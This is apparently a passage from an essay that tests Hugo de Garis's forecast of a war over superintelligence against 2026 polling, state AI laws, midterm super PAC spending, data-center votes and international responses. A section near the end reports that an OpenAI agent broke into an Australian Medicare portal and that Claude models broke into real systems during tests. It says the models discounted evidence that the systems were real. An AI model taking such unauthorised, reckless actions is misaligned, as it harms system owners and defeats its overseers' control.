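The size of the party gap also depends on the question, because most Republicans and Democrats agree that AI is risky but differ on how serious the risks are. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Two months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious.

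Americans largely agree that AI should stay under human control, the survey topic closest to de Garis's question of species dominance. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. De Garis's Cosmists could hardly share this view. When asked which party they trust more on AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% chose neither.

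### Experts and other countries

De Garis thought many people would choose the Cosmist side once they fully understood what artilects could become. Results from the firm Bryson Gillette, which tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do, suggest otherwise. Among those who scored high, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low.

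Respondents who work on AI answered differently from the rest, with 52% of those who had jobs in AI or machine learning supporting unrestricted development of advanced AI. So did 46% of those who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert. This may be because working on AI makes people favor it, or because people who favor it choose the work. De Garis presented his 2008 paper at a conference of AI researchers, and if many of his audiences were like that one, their even splits are less surprising.

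Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* also found the public more pessimistic than experts. It compared 1,005 US adults, surveyed in July 2025, with several hundred experts who had answered the same questions about AI's effect on curiosity, creativity and decision-making. The experts were not a random sample, and the questions did not cover extinction. The gap may be small on that subject. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

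*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. In Britain worry is growing, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Pew's 25 countries did not include China. This is a serious gap, because a worried majority in the United States would not stop artilects from being built if a more hopeful public elsewhere supported them.

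### How much the worry matters

Fear of extinction has not made AI a leading political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Because 25% expected extinction but didn't list AI, only about 2% did both. This means about 7% of those who expected extinction listed AI, hardly more than the 6% of voters overall.

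Someone who really expected AI to kill everyone would presumably rank it above the price of groceries. Perhaps these voters think the danger is distant or that politicians can't do anything about it. Or they may say they fear extinction without much thought and mean little by it. Whatever the reason, the low ranking makes it less impressive that large percentages of people report this fear.

The percentages also vary with the wording. Four months after Jain's survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A poll earlier in September found that 63% feared AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Some of the difference from 27% may reflect a real change in opinion, because the September polls followed warnings from industry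 figures, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) notes. But people can also be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely, and that concern alone would be enough for someone to take de Garis's Terran position.

Many people who worry about AI also use it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily personal use rose from 14% to 21% of adults between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of heavy users wanted more regulation than the government had provided, slightly below the 71% of non-users. People can consistently use a chatbot to draft letters and worry about superintelligence. This pattern also fits de Garis's forecast that uneasy owners would keep buying smarter machines.

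Much of the worry about AI has other causes, which is a harder problem for the forecast. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. A truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films but worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job. In the Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and 61% expected it to make children less safe online. Quinnipiac's respondents worried much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Someone with any of these fears could say that AI is developing too fast without having an opinion on artilects.

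The sharpest recent change was in opposition to new data centers in people's own area, which rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's surveys in February and March 2026 and in June and July. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39% over the same months, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

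## What regulation and elections since 2023 show

American politicians have argued about AI every year since 2023, but seldom about whether anyone should build superintelligence. Most disputes have been about what developers must disclose, when they are liable for harm, and whether states may regulate them. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates talked about AI mainly in connection with data centers, living costs and corruption.

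### State laws and the attempts to override them

| Measure | Main provision | Supporters | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Safety plans, outside audits and a means of shutdown for models costing over $100 million to train | AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Nancy Pelosi | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
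| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Anthropic | Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Hinton and Bengio | Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes |
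| Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws | States could not enforce most of their own AI rules | House Republican leaders, Senator Ted Cruz | 40 state attorneys general from both parties | The House passed it; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |

SB 1047 came closest to limiting the machines themselves. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. A Terran would have found this too weak, since a developer could still build the model and release it once the risk was reasonable. Opponents complained mainly about liability for what other people did with a model. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. The RAISE Act contained a similar prohibition when the legislature passed it, but Hochul negotiated its removal,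 and SB 53 never had one.

The fight over states' power to regulate AI didn't divide people the way de Garis forecast either. Supporters of the moratorium argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. Some of the Republicans who turned against it were defending laws that had nothing to do with superintelligence, such as Tennessee's protection of musicians' voices against imitation. In December 2025 President Trump tried another approach, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

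Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order needed no vote, so no roll call shows who supported or opposed it. It disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that it amounts to licensing in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials used this real power over frontier AI to decide when people could use finished models, whereas a Terran would want to stop companies from training them.

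In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

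The Sanders–Casar bill, which combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, is the proposal in Congress closest to a Terran demand. It had not become law by early December 2026. Representative Greg Casar promised that Democrats would call AI chief executives before Congress if they won the House. They won it, so the next Congress may debate de Garis's question more directly.

### What the AI money bought in the midterms

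Most of the AI industry's election money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Its leader is Brad Carson, the former congressman who spoke at one of Faggella's symposia. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

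The two networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. According to Stan, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had helped write the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. At the time, Fortune (2026) quoted the head of a technology trade group as calling this the only race in the country where the two sides had fought each other.

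The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The competitive race on which it spent the most was South Carolina's Senate election, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

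The $250 million in White's title combines AI and cryptocurrency money, with about $170 million coming from crypto, according to a later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The combined figures make AI's losses look larger than they were. In the twelve competitive races called by November 4, the two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but crypto groups spent more than $64 million of that on one Senate race in Ohio.

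Public First's results were mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. It spent $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska in the primary, and he kept his seat. It also spent $960,000 to help a Republican in Alabama through his primary, but he lost in November. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. But Democrats won both the House and the Senate (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), and many of these Republicans might have lost without any AI money in their races.

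### Data centers on the ballot

Opponents of data centers did much better than either network. Voters went against developers on 40 of 41 local data center measures. These measures were spread across ten states according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), and thirteen according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Trapnell lists the voters' worries as water and electricity use, noise, land use, and pressure on local utilities. Georgia and Maine elected governors who had called for a pause in construction.

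None of the concerns on Trapnell's list is about a machine that might replace humanity. Candidates raised similar concerns. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, most often linking the companies to living costs or corruption. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, so it had reason to emphasize how common the message was. One exception was an advertisement in Montana that featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

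How much AI seemed to matter to voters depended on what pollsters asked. Before the election, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cited a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue, compared with 22% for the economy. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, cited an exit poll in which 56% called AI data centers a "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Both results can be right, because voters in the earlier poll could name only one issue, and data centers can be a major factor for someone who cares more about prices. Neither poll shows that superintelligence was a central issue in the election.

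Even so, people who object to noise could end up slowing AI more than SB 53 does. Several Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Meta designed its Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, for about a gigawatt, 40 times as much. Companies can build elsewhere, so local bans mostly raise costs, but a national ban would be harder to avoid. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for a nationwide moratorium a week after the election. A Terran could support it for reasons most of its other supporters don't share, and might lose those allies if a company built a quiet data center with its own power supply.

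### Why the sides don't match the parties

De Garis expected Cosmists and Terrans to form their own parties, but no sizable party has formed around whether to build superintelligence. The US Transhumanist Party, founded in 2014, resembles the Cyborg party he imagined but has never won a seat in Congress. Team Mirai, which an AI engineer founded in Japan in 2025, has won seats in parliament, but its goal is to use software to improve government, not to promote or oppose building superintelligence.

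In the United States, the disagreement divides both existing parties. Newsom and Pelosi, both Democrats, opposed a bill by a Democratic state senator, while Republican senators helped defeat their own party's moratorium. Leading the Future and Public First each run one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Hashim and colleagues report that a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their ties to data centers. Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, wants to write the September accord into law. His headline, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026), treats the issue as one his party can still win.

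An issue that splits the old parties can lead to new ones, so these divisions don't refute de Garis's forecast. But the American electoral system makes it hard for small parties to win, and well-funded groups have found it more useful to have allies in both major parties. If AI does become a partisan issue, Democrats' growing worry about it in opinion surveys suggests that the split will be between the existing parties.

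Anthropic's role is harder to reconcile with the forecast. De Garis thought the people who build the machines would lead the Cosmists. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world, yet Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the company endorsed SB 53 and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit connected to three super PACs. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used for elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

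David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. Self-interest may play a part, but SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the law is poorly suited to hurting start-ups. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic believes AI is dangerous and that it can build AI more safely than others can. A company with that belief would want rules for everybody and would oppose a ban on building AI. Some safety researchers find this position inadequate. Daniel Kokotajlo welcomed a proposal by Amodei to slow the pace of development but complained that Amodei seemed unwilling to slow down alone.

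### From incidents to a ban

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

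This is the kind of event de Garis expected to turn the public against the machines, though on a much smaller scale than the poisonings and economic crashes in his forecast. The most direct response came from a developer, OpenAI. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says training resumed without live internet access and with a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

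On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. The plaintiffs are seeking through the courts something close to what de Garis's Terrans wanted.

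Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on November 30 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The compact would also promote beneficial uses of AI, which suggests that he is not seeking a ban.

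No government had banned further development of frontier AI by early December 2026. By the standard set out at the start, incidents that lead only to reporting rules and tests are evidence against de Garis's forecast. This evidence is weak because he thought a ban might take a series of incidents, and the ones in 2026 did limited harm. An incident that killed many people would be a stronger test.

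### Advisers, priests and rival powers

De Garis predicted advisory boards that would repeat the visionaries' warnings. The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023 are similar, but they mostly measure what models can do. In December 2026, for example, the British institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. In 2025 both governments replaced "safety" in the institutes' names, Britain with "security" and the United States with "standards and innovation". An AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions a planned 10-person board to oversee AI safety, which would be closer to what de Garis described.

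De Garis was right that the clergy would join the debate. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that giving AI systems rights could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). A Cosmist would reject much of this, but the Pope was talking about how people should govern AI, while de Garis's priests ask how intelligent anyone should let it become.

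His early doubt that military rivals would keep to a ban has held up best. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety the same week he signed the September accord (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Since November 19, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. That same month *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

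So people close to power in both countries have described the danger, but neither government has offered to stop. De Garis did not consider that the rivalry itself could slow AI development. The chip rule makes a mutual halt less likely by increasing distrust, but it may slow Chinese development even without one. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all access to overseas data centers, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

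### The dates and the technology

| Stage | When de Garis expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectuals debate whether to build artilects | 2000 to 2010 | A small number of specialists did; the wider public debate began in 2023 |
| An artificial brain industry | Established by 2010, thriving by 2020 | Neural networks were in wide commercial use by 2020, but they were not copies of brains |
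| Talking machines that visibly improve | After the debate had begun | Voice assistants from the early 2010s, ChatGPT from November 2022 |
| Government advisory boards | As machines came close to human performance | Institutes in Britain and the United States from November 2023 |
| Parties for and against artilects | At about the same time as the boards | None of any size |
| A ban after one or more incidents | After the first sabotage | Incidents in 2026, no ban |

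The public debate came later than de Garis expected, and very capable machines came sooner. He thought people would argue for decades before the machines were good enough to frighten them, but less than four years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the break-in at the Medicare portal. That left people little time to form the parties and develop the mutual hatred that his war requires, which may partly explain why so few have.

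De Garis deserves some credit for predicting that machines that improved noticeably from one model to the next would bring AI into national politics. He deserves less credit for his account of how they would be built, because networks trained on text set off the political response while nanotechnology of the kind he described was still hypothetical. When a forecaster gets an outcome right for the wrong reasons, people have less cause to trust the rest of the forecast, especially the parts that depend on those reasons.

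Early arrival causes a further problem, which de Garis recognized. If machines suddenly escape human control, the political debate no longer matters. Burnham warned in November 2026 that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. If that is correct, the decades of argument that de Garis expected to lead to war may never happen.

The technology also affects whether a ban could work. De Garis thought Cosmists might evade one by working in a basement or on an asteroid. The frontier AI of 2026 needs specialized chips, which governments can license, and large buildings, which the residents of a small town in Ohio can vote against. Unless training comes to need far less computing power, the local power company would notice a secret Cosmist project's electricity use.
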